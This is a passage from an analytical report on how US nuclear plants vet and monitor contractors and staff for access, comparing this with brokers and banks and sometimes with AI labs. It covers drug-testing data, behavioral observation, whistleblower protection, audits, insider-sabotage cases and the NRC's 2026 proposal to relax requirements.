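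A contractor can also keep its employees' authorization current between outages by training them, putting them through random drug testing and behavioral observation, and reviewing their conduct every year. If it never lets this coverage lapse for more than 30 days, the next plant mainly has to confirm the worker's identity and get a signed consent form. An AI lab that hires the same contractors repeatedly could copy this arrangement, although somebody would have to pay for observing them in the months they are not working for the lab.

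A contractor that vets its own welders has a conflict of interest, because it earns money when they get into the plant and loses a placement when it makes an adverse finding about one of them. Under the industry guidance, the contractor must tell the first plant that receives a worker about any adverse information it finds during an initial investigation, but the operator would struggle to notice if the contractor asked fewer questions.

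Audits are the main protection against this. Operators must currently audit off-site contractors' services about once a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would extend the interval to two years, compared with three for operators' own programs. The agency proposes a shorter interval for contractors because operators cannot easily observe what they do. That is also a reason to keep the annual audit, particularly when these companies supply much of the outage workforce.

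### Why operators can't clear everyone months ahead

Operators cannot avoid a rush by starting checks far in advance, because the information that investigators collect is valid for only 30 days. An operator that finishes checking a new electrician in early August cannot use that file to grant first-time access in October.

Under the industry guidance, a worker who is not under observation must supply additional personal history if the investigation takes more than 30 days from the date of the application. Investigators then check any new employment, and the reviewing official considers any new disclosures. This is less work than starting again, but the update comes when the access office is busiest.

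The alternative is to approve the electrician in August and immediately put him into a program of observation and random testing. NMC allowed workers to wait in this status, with their authorization complete but no badge, until a plant needed them. This works for contractors with a stable workforce but is less useful for the extra laborers a contractor hires two weeks before the outage.

### An example with 1,000 workers

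Operators do not publish how many of their outage workers fall into each tier, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose a plant needs 1,000 contractors, and investigators must contact three employers for each person away for 31 to 365 days, four for each person away for one to three years, and six for each newcomer.

| Time since last access | Workers | Employer contacts before entry | Employer contacts after entry | Interviews with references |
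|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days or less | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 to 365 days | 350 | 0 | 1,050 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 years | 150 | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| 3 years or more, or never | 100 | 600 | 0 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,200** | **1,050** | **500** |

If the operator had to treat every worker as a newcomer, it would need 6,000 employer contacts, 2,000 reference interviews and 1,000 psychological assessments before the outage. With the tiers, it needs 1,200 contacts, 500 interviews and 250 assessments.

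The 1,050 later contacts could still cause a staffing problem. If all 350 people in the third row started on the same day, investigators would have five business days to finish, or 210 contacts a day. If each investigator completed 15 contacts a day, the work would take 14 investigators. The operator could reduce that number by staggering arrivals, which is possible because scaffold builders usually need to start before welders.

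More than a third of the temporary workforce could therefore be inside the plant before anyone confirms what they have done since their last outage. With the extension, this could last ten business days, about half of a month-long outage. A contractor on a ten-day job might leave before the check is due, though investigators must still report anything adverse they learn afterwards.

If 1 percent of these 350 people had lost a job for theft or violence since their last outage, three or four of them would be working in the plant until a former employer mentioned it. That risk seems tolerable where guards search people at the entrance and colleagues watch one another, especially since all 350 have passed a full investigation before. It would be harder to defend if one of them had administrator rights on a plant network.

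Drug testing can also hold up the queue, because the 600 people in the last three rows must give a specimen before they enter. The June 2026 proposal would let operators use oral fluid instead of urine for any drug test. This might shorten the wait, since a collector can take a mouth swab without a private bathroom.

### How long vetting takes and what it costs

NMC told its supervisors to expect processing to take one to two weeks after its security staff received correctly completed forms. Operators seldom publish such estimates, and this one is more than twenty years old. Electronic forms have probably made some steps faster, but an employer that does not answer can still delay a file for three business days. NMC's investigators tried to reach such an employer on each of the three days. They could turn to another source on the first day only if the employer refused to answer or had a known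 policy of replying late or not at all.

The estimate also leaves out any time workers spend correcting the forms. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *EB 16-26a*, a bulletin from an industry efficiency campaign, tries to reduce the delay by giving every utility and contractor a standard personal history questionnaire. A companion bulletin aims to cut repeated training, and the institute's *EB 16-26d* recommends contracts that require workers to arrive trained and qualified. These changes may save time without weakening any check, because repeating a course provides no new information about the worker.

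Neither operators nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission seems to publish a cost per worker. The cost must vary a great deal between tiers, since a newcomer needs a psychological assessment, an FBI search and several hours of an investigator's time, while clearing a worker with current access elsewhere takes a clerk only a few minutes.

Figures for broker-dealers are easier to find. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024) estimates that about 4,480 firms and other covered entities prepare 289,780 fingerprint cards a year, or roughly 65 each. It allows half an hour per card at $310 an hour, or $155 a card and $44.9 million a year for the industry. With the FBI's current $13 fee, the cost is about $168 per person, before any charge from a fingerprinting vendor.

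The hourly rate is high because the SEC took salaries from a 2013 survey and multiplied them by 5.35 to cover bonuses, benefits and overhead. Without that multiplier, the half hour costs about $29. A firm that already has a compliance department probably spends closer to that on each additional card.

Broker-dealers also face much less time pressure, because they hire throughout the year and registered staff can start before the FBI answers. There is no comparable estimate for banks, because the FDIC does not prescribe a standard set of checks.

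Security clearances take much longer than vetting in nuclear power or finance. In 2025 a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average, and the background investigation typically costs several thousand dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) raised the fees it charges licensees for its own clearances because each application was taking longer to review. If the agency had adopted its 1977 proposal to require clearances for nearly all plant staff, operators would have had to choose most of their outage workers many months ahead or find escorts for those who joined late. Private vetting is faster partly because it examines less of a person's life.

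### What goes wrong in a hurry

The most serious gap is in detecting arrests, because the industry guidance does not list a new FBI search among the steps for people away for 31 to 365 days. If police arrested an ironworker for assault in July and he returns in October, the operator will probably learn about it only if he discloses it or a former employer mentions it. Hiding an arrest is grounds for losing access, which should deter people who expect the operator to find out. But he may need access for only three weeks, and the next routine criminal record check may be several years away.

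The reviewers are also under pressure. NMC let access specialists take over reviewing duties from the site's lead official at peak times, such as before an outage. In the 1,000-worker example, an official would have to review the 600 applications in the last three rows. Over ten working days, that is 60 a day, or eight minutes each. Most files contain nothing adverse and take less time, but one official could not also weigh several difficult cases properly. Extra reviewers can handle the volume, though they may have less practice in judging a doubtful record.

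Operators can also use exceptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) allowed for "exigent circumstances" in its guidance on foreign workers' immigration status. This flexibility is reasonable when a government database is out of date, but an operator losing nearly a million dollars a day may be too quick to judge circumstances exigent.

A manager who cannot get a worker cleared in time can still ask for the worker to be escorted. NMC even let a person whose access was on hold enter on a visitor badge if its security managers approved. Escorts must have unescorted access, so each one is a cleared worker who is not doing other work. During an outage, this makes it tempting to give one escort too many people to watch.

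The last problem is ending contractors' access when they leave. NMC asked managers to report a departure no later than five days after the worker stopped needing access. The backup was a monthly review of access lists. NMC sent the lists out by the seventh of each month and suspended the workers on any list that a supervisor had not returned within 31 days. A contractor who left on October 8 might therefore keep active access until December 8 if his manager forgot to report his departure and then ignored the November list. He would still have to get past the guards at the plant's gate to use it, whereas a contractor whose account stayed open at an AI lab could log in from home.

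## Monitoring people after access is granted

A background investigation covers the years before someone gets access. An employee who passes it honestly can still fall into debt later, start drinking, or become angry enough with a manager to do damage. Nuclear operators therefore keep monitoring people for as long as they have unescorted access, mostly through their colleagues. Banks and broker-dealers focus more on monitoring transactions, accounts and messages.

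### Training everyone to watch everyone

Nuclear operators monitor staff through behavioral observation, which requires trained staff and supervisors to notice and report worrying conduct by the people around them. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule, workers must pass an examination before they get access, and anyone who fails must train again and retake it. Workers then take a refresher about every 12 months or pass the examination again instead. Operators may teach by video, computer or assigned reading, so in a weak program the refresher could be just an hour of clicking through slides.

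Nuclear Energy Institute guidance requires everyone, from scaffold builders to shift managers, to receive the same level of training. Much of the course covers impairment from alcohol, drugs, fatigue and other causes. The guidance also gives two examples more relevant to sabotage: unusual interest in security or operations outside the person's own job, and frequent unexplained absences from assigned work.

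Suppose an electrician keeps asking guards which doors have cameras, and twice in one week nobody can find him during his shift. A coworker must report this to a supervisor, another designated manager or the reviewing official. A supervisor who receives the report must promptly pass it on to the reviewing official, who reassesses the electrician's access.

The official decides how far to investigate, and might read the electrician's file, question the foreman or arrange a clinical interview. A report does not automatically suspend anyone's access, but if it gives the official reason to doubt the electrician's trustworthiness or reliability, the official must withdraw or terminate his access until the inquiry is over. The access rule sets no deadline for the inquiry.

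The electrician may turn out to have been applying for a job as a guard and slipping away to phone a sick parent. He would then get his access back. Applicants need not disclose some past withdrawals of access, such as those over a late recheck or a self-reported arrest, but the rule does not list withdrawals that followed a colleague's report. Read literally, it could let the next plant ask the electrician about the unfounded suspicion. This may be a drafting oversight, but it gives workers a reason to hesitate before reporting someone they like.

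Under the guidance, if a company dismisses someone who has access, or lets them resign to avoid dismissal, the reviewing official must also consider whether the same conduct makes them untrustworthy. A mechanic whom a contractor fires for fighting therefore does not automatically keep his access by joining another contractor at the same plant.

### Reporting one's own arrests

Workers with access must promptly report any arrest, charge, indictment or conviction, and any other legal action against them that requires a court appearance or could lead to jail or a court order. Parking and speeding tickets are exempt. On the day the report arrives, the reviewing official must evaluate it and decide again whether the person should have access.

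The operator must explain this duty in writing before it grants access. The duty also covers the period between filling in the personal history questionnaire and getting the badge, when the FBI search may already have come back clean.

A worker arrested for drunk driving might be suspended within days if they report it, but they could hide the arrest until the next scheduled recheck. The recheck partly tests the worker's honesty, because the guidance has operators compare the new criminal record with what the worker reported.

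### Yearly reviews and periodic rechecks

Each worker's immediate supervisor must also review the worker's conduct once a year. The supervisor describes any unconventional behavior or discipline, considers whether the worker needs a medical or psychological referral, and includes colleagues' concerns. A supervisor who has not seen the worker often enough to form a reasonable opinion must interview them.

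This works best for permanent staff. The guidance requires the review only for people who have held authorization for at least 365 consecutive days, and operators do not have to tell other plants whether a review has taken place. A pipefitter who spends six weeks at each of five plants might never be reviewed, unless his contractor keeps his authorization current between jobs.

The criminal and credit checks from the original investigation recur every few years, more often for the critical group.

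| Check | Most people with access | Critical group |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral observation | Continuous | Continuous |
| Refresher training or examination | About every 12 months | About every 12 months |
| Supervisory review | Every year | Every year |
| FBI record and credit history | Within 5 years | Within 3 years |
| Psychological reassessment | None scheduled | Within 5 years |

The critical group includes reactor operators, network administrators, staff who run equipment outside the control room, armed guards, people who search for weapons and explosives, senior security staff, and the managers who can grant access to others. These people could do great harm themselves or help someone else do it.

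The criminal and credit checks must take place within 30 days of each other, so the reviewing official sees both for the same period. If any recheck or review is late, the operator must withdraw the person's access until it is complete. A clinician who finds something during a psychological reassessment that could affect the person's reliability must tell the official within 24 hours.

If arrests are spread evenly over time, an arrest that a worker hides goes undiscovered for an average of two and a half years under a five-year cycle and a year and a half under a three-year one. Both are long compared with the time someone needs to do damage.

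### Rap Back

Rap Back, an FBI subscription service, can close most of that gap. An organization with legal authority to run fingerprint checks asks the FBI to keep a person's prints and subscribes to updates about that person. If police later arrest the person and send in fingerprints, the FBI's system matches them to the stored set and notifies the subscriber, directly or through a state agency. The organization obtains the new record if it is still entitled to see it. It must end the subscription when the person leaves.

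US airports already use the service for workers with security badges. The nuclear access rule does not require it, and neither does the fingerprinting rule for broker-dealers, which requires prints only at hiring. Broker-dealers could not subscribe without changing how they handle prints, because FINRA's vendors must delete them so soon.

Like the original search, the service misses foreign arrests, and it also misses cases where the police issue a summons without taking fingerprints. But for an employer that already pays for fingerprinting, it is probably the cheapest large improvement, because it doesn't depend on workers disclosing their own arrests or on colleagues being willing to report them.

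### Random drug and alcohol tests

The fitness-for-duty rules require operators to test people in five situations: before they get access, at random, when someone has cause for suspicion, after certain accidents, and as follow-up for people with an earlier violation. A physician reviews each positive drug result for a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription, before it counts.

Workers return to the pool immediately after a random test. At the required 50 percent rate, some are therefore tested twice, and only about 39 percent would be tested at least once in a year. A worker whose drug use was detectable on one day in ten would have only about a 5 percent chance of failing a random test that year (0.5 × 0.1). Random testing therefore depends heavily on deterrence.

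Operators must send their results to the regulator before March 1 each year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The public sees them much later, if at all. In May 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance Reports* page listed no annual summary more recent than 2015. Later figures have come out in presentations to a federal advisory board on drug testing. The most detailed are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Experience and Status of Regulatory Issues* (2021), which gives draft results for 2020:

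| 2020 (draft) | Plant employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 40,001 | 84,397 |
| People who tested positive | 127 | 918 |
| Positive rate, all tests | 0.32% | 1.09% |
| Positive rate, random tests | 0.23% | 0.92% |

Pre-access tests identified about two-thirds of the 1,045 people counted as positive, a group that includes those who refused a test or tampered with it. Random tests identified another 23 percent, roughly 240 people, who already had access. Alcohol was the most common substance among employees, and marijuana among contractors.

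In its June 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) said that contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees, based on about 35 years of data. The gap was wider in 2020, when contractors tested positive more than three times as often across all tests and four times as often on random ones.

The proposal also states that identified attempts to cheat the test make up about 25 to 30 percent of drug testing violations each year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Program Updates* (2023) counted 264 such attempts in draft data for 2022, nearly 94 percent of them by contractors. These figures include only attempts that operators detected.

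Older data give a rough idea of how much behavioral observation adds. In 1996, 16 percent of 848 tests for cause were positive, compared with 0.32 percent of 62,307 random tests, according to Nuclear Regulatory Commission figures. Tests for cause were about fifty times as likely to be positive, but random tests found more people in total, 202 against 138.

If operators were testing at the required 50 percent rate, those 62,307 tests imply a workforce of about 125,000, of whom around 400 would have tested positive on a typical day. Tests for cause found 138 positives in the whole year. Many of the others probably used drugs at home and showed no sign of it at work. The comparison suggests that colleagues report visible impairment fairly accurately but miss many people who would test positive.

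Fitness-for-duty rules also cover fatigue. Control-room operators, guards and certain maintenance staff may generally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. A tired operator with no bad intentions can still open the wrong valve, as a saboteur might. Drug tests also help with vetting, because an addict may need money or be open to blackmail, but they can't detect bad intentions in someone who is sober.

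### How brokers and banks watch their staff

Finance has no general duty to observe colleagues. A broker-dealer must update a registered person's Form U4, normally within 30 days of learning about an event such as a criminal charge, a bankruptcy or a customer complaint. The firm often has to rely on the broker to report such events. Many firms ask their brokers every year to confirm that the form is accurate, which is useful mainly as a deterrent, since a false answer is a further offense.

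FINRA compensates by making firms monitor what their staff do. Brokers must tell their firm in writing before taking paid outside work, and the firm can restrict or forbid it. If a broker wants to sell investments outside the firm for pay, the firm must approve the sale and supervise it as if it were the firm's own. In March 2025 FINRA proposed merging these rules into one focused on investment-related activities.

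Staff also need their employer's consent to open a trading account at another broker-dealer. The firm must review trades in the accounts of staff and their families for signs of insider trading, and it must have procedures for reviewing business emails and other correspondence. A nuclear plant has no close equivalent, because no record of transactions would show that a technician is considering sabotage. An AI lab has one in its access logs, which record who opened or copied which files.

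Brokers allowed to work despite a disqualification are usually placed under heightened supervision, and FINRA's 2018 guidance recommends the same for other brokers with a history of misconduct. A typical plan names a supervisor, who checks the broker's customer accounts and correspondence more often. Nuclear operators, by contrast, either trust someone to be alone near the equipment or do not, although they do test people more often after a drug violation.

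Banks also use mandatory time off as a control. Guidance from the FDIC in 1995 and the Federal Reserve in 1996 encourages them to make staff in sensitive positions take at least two consecutive weeks off each year while someone else does their work. The guidance is not law, but examiners can ask why a bank has no such policy.

Required leave works because many frauds stay hidden only while the person committing them keeps covering them up. Suppose a loan clerk steals one customer's payment, covers it with the next customer's, and covers that one with a third. As long as she is at work, every account looks right within a day or two. When a colleague takes over for two weeks and credits the next payment to the right account, the shortfall appears. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should therefore make the absence long enough for pending transactions to clear, cut off the employee's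 remote access, and stop colleagues from carrying out instructions the employee phones in.

Société Générale, a French bank, learned the value of mandatory leave in January 2008, when it lost €4.9 billion unwinding positions hidden by a trader, Jérôme Kerviel. He had taken only a few days off the previous year. That April, FINRA recommended that firms require traders to take vacations.

Banks make staff take leave so that others can inspect their work, but nuclear operators treat a long absence as a risk. If a worker spends more than 30 days in a row outside any approved program, the operator must end their access, because nobody has been observing them. Mandatory leave could help against an engineer who has to keep a hidden account or altered code from being noticed, but it would do little against someone who copies a file once, because they don't have to keep covering it up.

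### Why colleagues stay silent

Behavioral observation fails if people notice something and keep it to themselves. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear it too. Something similar may happen at a plant where a thousand people have the same duty to report, because each can assume that someone who knows the colleague better has already spoken up.

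Signs that a colleague is an insider threat are usually ambiguous, and the colleague may be a friend. In *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), a study for the Defense Department, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and coworkers of people with security clearances were willing to report conduct obviously linked to security, such as passing documents to foreigners. The supervisors and coworkers were much less willing to report drinking or money troubles, because they could not see what these had to do with security and did not want to damage a colleague's career.

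This is a problem for nuclear programs, which seek reports of those milder signs because a report may come too late once the link to sabotage is obvious.

People also worry about what will happen to them if they raise a concern. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries. About 85 percent could recall a time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. Their most common fear was being seen as negative and damaging their relationships. The sample was small and the interviews covered workplace problems in general, so the study helps explain why people stay silent but doesn't show how often staff at a plant report concerns.

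Workers who stay silent are also usually right that their colleague is not a threat. Suppose one of the 1,000 people at a plant is planning sabotage. His colleagues have a 50 percent chance of noticing and reporting him over a year, and each innocent worker has a 2 percent chance of being reported by mistake. The reviewing official can expect about 20 reports about innocent people and, on average, half a report about the saboteur, so only about one report in 41 is about the saboteur.

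The operator still wants all of these reports, since looking into 20 innocent people does far less harm than sabotage at a reactor. But the coworker sees a small chance of preventing something terrible and a large chance of getting a friend suspended. Whether people report will depend largely on how the official treats those who turn out to be innocent. Quick inquiries, pay during suspension and a clean record afterwards would make it easier to report someone. Concealing the reporter's name offers limited protection, because in a crew of six the suspect can usually guess who it was.

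The nuclear industry has two advantages over most workplaces. The duty to report is explicit and everyone has passed an exam on it, so a worker can explain a report as something the rules required. Colleagues also see one another in person all day, while engineers at an AI lab who work partly from home would do so much less.

### Reports against people who raise safety concerns

A program that lets anyone question a colleague's reliability can also silence critics. For example, an engineer who believes that her plant has skipped inspections of an emergency pump might ask other departments for records, argue with her manager and become visibly upset. Her manager could then report that she is erratic and unusually interested in matters outside her job. The guidance lists such interest as an example of a warning sign. If the reviewing official finds reason to doubt her reliability, she immediately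 loses access and can no longer look at the pump.

The manager may be sincere. Many conscientious people who raise safety concerns are stubborn and under strain by the time anyone listens, and a saboteur scouting the plant would ask for some of the same records. The official has to interpret her conduct using information that comes mostly from the person she criticized.

The main protection for nuclear workers who report problems is 10 CFR 50.7, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that bars operators and their contractors from punishing workers for protected activities. These include reporting a possible violation to the employer or the agency, refusing to take part in one, and testifying about it. Punishment includes dismissal and other changes to a worker's pay or conditions of employment. The rule also invalidates agreements that would stop a worker from going to the agency. The agency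 can fine an operator for a breach or take action against its license.

The worker herself can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Labor Department. She must complain within 180 days and show that her protected activity contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without that activity. That standard favors the worker, but an employer can meet it more easily when it has a file of colleagues' reports about her behavior.

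In 1996 the Labor Department upheld a complaint by an engineer at Florida Power & Light. The company had ordered him to undergo a psychological evaluation after he raised safety concerns. The case had taken several years.

These delays are the weak point of the protection. A reviewing official can withdraw the engineer's access in an afternoon, but her complaint may take months or years, and by then the outage in which someone could have inspected the pump will be over. The access rule does not clearly entitle her to an internal review while an inquiry is still open. Under 50.7, an operator can still act against a whistleblower who comes to work drunk. It needs that freedom because otherwise a saboteur could protect himself by filing a safety complaint first.

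The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's nonbinding 1996 policy statement urges operators to maintain a workplace where people can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. Many plants also run an employee concerns program, which takes complaints outside the management chain. The reviewing official could go further by asking, for every report, whether the person reported has recently raised a safety concern and whether that concern was about whoever filed the report. If both are true, someone outside that manager's department should gather the facts, and the engineer's concern about the pump should go to an inspector the same day, whatever the official decides about her access.

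## Testing whether the programs work

An operator can count the applicants it turned away, but not how many of them would have done harm, how many people never applied because they expected a background check, or how many insiders were never caught. Most evidence about vetting is therefore indirect, coming from audits, studies of insiders who were caught, and a few cases in which someone with approved access turned out to be dangerous.

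### What the numbers can show

An operator knows how many people it denied access, how many failed a drug test and how many rechecks were late. These figures mostly measure the program's activity rather than its effectiveness. If a plant turns away 1 percent of applicants one year and 2 percent the next, its investigators may have become more thorough, or a contractor may have started recruiting less reliable people.

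A count of zero can also be misleading. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that no plant operator has ever used the special procedure for reporting cyberattacks, but operators had been reporting cyber events through the general channels for safety and security problems.

Serious sabotage is so rare that its absence proves little. Suppose US plants would suffer one serious case every ten years on average without vetting, and vetting cuts that to one every twenty. The chance of a decade with no serious case would be about 37 percent without vetting and 61 percent with it. Such a decade would be only weak evidence that vetting works, and it would take many decades to settle the question.

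Some insiders are caught only by luck. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving employee of a Russian nuclear facility who stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took so little each time that the losses fell within the facility's normal margin of error. Police found the uranium only because they arrested him with acquaintances who had stolen some batteries. Otherwise, the facility's security record would have shown no sign of the theft.

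### Audits, inspections and planted samples

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule requires an operator to audit its whole vetting program about every 24 months, and off-site contractors about every 12 months. The auditors must be independent of those who run the program, and at least one must know vetting work well. They report to senior managers, and the operator must correct any problems they find.

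Operators can share their audits of a contractor, so a screening company that serves ten plants doesn't need a separate audit from each one every year. But if the shared audit is careless, all ten plants may rely on its mistakes.

An auditor typically checks a sample of files for what the rule requires, such as a signed consent form and interviews with two references the applicant did not list. This finds missing steps more easily than false ones. If a contractor's investigators invented an interview in 2 percent of files, an auditor who sampled 50 files would have a 64 percent chance of picking at least one of those files (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but would then have to call the reference to notice the fraud.

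NRC inspectors also examine access authorization roughly every three years and grade their findings by significance. The agency withholds most details of security findings from the public, so outsiders cannot count how often plants wrongly approve someone.

Operators test their drug laboratories and guards more directly, by sending the laboratories samples with known contents and staging mock attacks on their own plants. The access rule requires no such test of background investigators. An operator could run one by inventing an applicant and arranging for a cooperating employer to say, if anyone called, that it had dismissed him for theft. If the investigator's file didn't mention the dismissal, the operator would have found a failure that an audit of paperwork might never show. An AI lab could test a screening vendor in the same way for little more than the price of a few background checks.

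By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would halve the required tactical drills for guards from four a year to two, let each guard take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, and reduce the number of planted drug samples. The agency argues that established plants have shown consistently good results. That is a reasonable ground for testing less often, but nobody has comparable results for background investigations.

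### Four cases at nuclear plants

In 1979, two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured a caustic chemical over 62 of the 64 new fuel assemblies in storage. They said they wanted to expose poor safety and security, and a jury convicted them later that year. The NRC had no access rule for power plants at the time. Both men might have passed even today's checks, because a record search covers past crimes and a credit report covers money trouble, and neither would reveal a grievance about the plant.

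The Surry fuel had not yet been in a reactor, so the attack released no radiation. That supports the agency's 2026 argument that a new plant can safely wait until it first loads fuel to start its access program. But the men still did expensive damage, and an operator that missed such damage might load the fuel. The agency bases its argument partly on an exemption it gave two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2021.

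**Sharif Mobley, 2002–2008.** Mobley, an American from New Jersey, worked as a laborer for contractors at several nuclear plants in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland, often during refueling outages. He passed the required checks. In March 2010 Yemeni forces detained him in a sweep of suspected al-Qaeda members. The authorities accused him of killing a guard while trying to escape from a hospital.

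No public evidence shows that Mobley harmed a plant or planned to. His early checks may have been accurate, since he seems to have become more radical during those years. Press reports after his arrest quoted people who remembered him talking about holy war at work. A new FBI search would have missed this, but a colleague could have reported it.

In 2012, staff at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found engine coolant in the oil of a backup diesel generator, and the operator told the NRC that someone might have tampered with it. The public was in little danger because both reactors were already shut down over damaged equipment, although the plant would have needed the generator if other power had failed. Nobody has publicly identified a culprit or established that the contamination was deliberate. If it was, whoever did it probably had approved access.

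In August 2014 someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 liters of oil from the turbine, which overheated. The reactor stayed offline until December, and the damage cost well over $100 million. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped. Investigators suspected an insider but have never publicly identified one.

The sabotage investigation also drew attention to another man, Ilyass Boughalab. He had inspected welds at Doel for a contractor and left in 2012 to fight in Syria, so he could not have opened the valve. He had passed a Belgian government security check. The US debate in the 1970s was partly about whether government vetting would work better than private vetting. Boughalab's case suggests that government checks can fail in much the same way as private ones, though a single case can't show which fails more often.

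In two of the four cases, nobody knows who did it, so we can't tell what vetting had found about them. In the other two, the checks seem to have found nothing alarming because there was little to find. Bunn and Sagan draw the same lesson from a wider set of insiders, and warn organizations against relying on background checks or assuming that staff will recognize warning signs.

One of their examples is Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the anthrax that killed five people in 2001. He had described delusional thoughts to a colleague by email before the attacks, and he kept his access to anthrax for years afterwards. He died in 2008 before any trial, and outside scientists later questioned part of the laboratory evidence. His guilt remains disputed, but the failure to act on his emails does not depend on whether he was guilty.

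Because Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security failed, their guide is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often vetting works. It would not include, for example, a saboteur whom a plant had turned away.

### Bank insiders with clean records

Banks have more cases to study because fraud is far more common than sabotage. The US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity center at Carnegie Mellon University, studied insiders who had used computers to harm their employers. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (2004), by Marisa Randazzo and colleagues, covers 23 incidents carried out by 26 people between 1996 and 2002. Most wanted money, and most used ordinary commands that their jobs allowed.

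About 27 percent of these insiders had an earlier arrest, so a perfect search of arrest records would have flagged roughly seven of the 26. Some of those arrests would have had nothing to do with honesty.

Even those seven might not be unusual. Robert Brame and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Cumulative Prevalence of Arrest From Ages 8 to 23 in a National Sample* that about 30 percent of young Americans had been arrested by age 23, excluding minor traffic offenses. By that comparison, the bank insiders were no more likely than other people to have a record. But banks already turn away many people with convictions, so their honest staff probably have fewer arrests than the general public. The study of insiders did not include a comparison group of honest bank employees, which is needed to measure how much an arrest predicts.

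Michelle Keeney and colleagues found a similar share of prior arrests, about 30 percent, among 49 insiders who had sabotaged computer systems or data (*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, 2005). But about 80 percent of the saboteurs had worried others with their behavior at work beforehand, compared with about 27 percent of the bank insiders. Many of the saboteurs were angry about a dismissal or a dispute, which is easier to notice than greed.

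The comparison is rough because the researchers interviewed people who already knew how each case ended. Coworkers may remember an argument as a warning sign only after the colleague has deleted the company's files.

Adam Cummings and colleagues (2012) looked at a later set of 80 frauds, most of them by insiders, in *Illicit Cyber Activity Involving Fraud in the U.S. Financial Services Sector*. The insiders had typically worked for the bank for more than five years before they began, so a check at hiring would have been badly out of date. Their frauds went undetected for an average of 32 months. Audits, customers and suspicious colleagues uncovered most of the frauds, while software caught only about 6 percent. Monitoring software has improved since, so a bank would probably do better today.

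These studies also have the problem that Smirnov illustrates, because researchers could study only the people who were caught. The most careful thieves may have had cleaner records and calmer manners than those people did.

### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to change

The June 2026 proposal treats some parts of vetting as more useful than others. The main changes that affect vetting are:

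| Requirement | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history recheck | Every 3 or 5 years | None |
| Supervisor's yearly review | For people who keep their access | Only if the supervisor sees the person too seldom to judge them |
| Criminal record recheck | Every 3 or 5 years | Less often for operators that join a federal monitoring service |
| Reapproval of lists for vital areas | Every 31 days | Less often for the same operators |
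| Audit of the operator's own program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audit of contractors | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Fitness-for-duty refresher training | Every year | Every 2 years |

The agency proposes to end credit rechecks, which it says "add little value". It cites operating experience and says that criminal record updates and behavioral observation are better at finding new problems. It may be right, but the proposal does not include the number of rechecks operators have run or how many led them to withdraw someone's access. Operators should have those numbers. If 50,000 rechecks had uncovered only three problems that nobody already knew about, the case for ending them would be strong.

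The argument also depends on behavioral observation, which other parts of the package would weaken. Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) reported the change to refresher training, which covers how to recognize impairment in colleagues. Fewer supervisors would also have to write yearly reviews. Each change may be harmless alone, but the agency can't keep citing observation as the reason to drop other checks while cutting back the training and reviews that observation relies on.

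There is a case for the change to supervisory reviews. A foreman who works beside an electrician every day already has a duty to report worrying behavior, so a yearly form may add little. But the form does make the foreman think about the electrician once a year and ask whether colleagues have concerns. Operators that use the exemption should still record which supervisors see their staff often enough to qualify. Otherwise, managers who rarely see their staff could claim it too.

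The best-supported change would relax requirements for operators that subscribe to Rap Back, the FBI's arrest notification service, because a prompt notice of an arrest is more useful than a search years later. To qualify, an operator would have to join through an agreement between the NRC and the government service. Excusing these operators from reapproving the access lists for vital areas makes less sense, since Rap Back would not reveal that a mechanic had changed jobs. Operators should probably keep reviewing those lists monthly whatever the final rule says.

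The longer gap between contractor audits lowers the chance of finding a false file. In the earlier example, an auditor who samples 50 files has a 64 percent chance of picking a false one. Two yearly audits would together give an 87 percent chance, while one audit in the same two years would still give only 64 percent. An operator could make up the difference by sampling about 100 files each time, but the proposal does not seem to require this.

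The agency replies that its own inspectors would still oversee the programs, but they may have less capacity to do so. According to FedScoop, the NRC has been losing staff faster than usual, and the White House's budget plan for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. These staff losses make it harder to accept fewer audits by operators.

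The proposal would also extend the lighter Part 53 vetting program to reactors licensed under the older rules, if sabotage there could not release radiation above set limits. This change is based on how little damage an insider could do at those reactors, not on any claim about how well vetting works.

In a question about new plants that do not qualify, the NRC asked the public whether it should limit some of the changes to experienced operators. Much of the proposal rests on the record of plants that have operated for decades, and a new company has no such record. The limit would be sensible, at least for drills and random drug tests, since the NRC justifies relaxing them by pointing to a good record.

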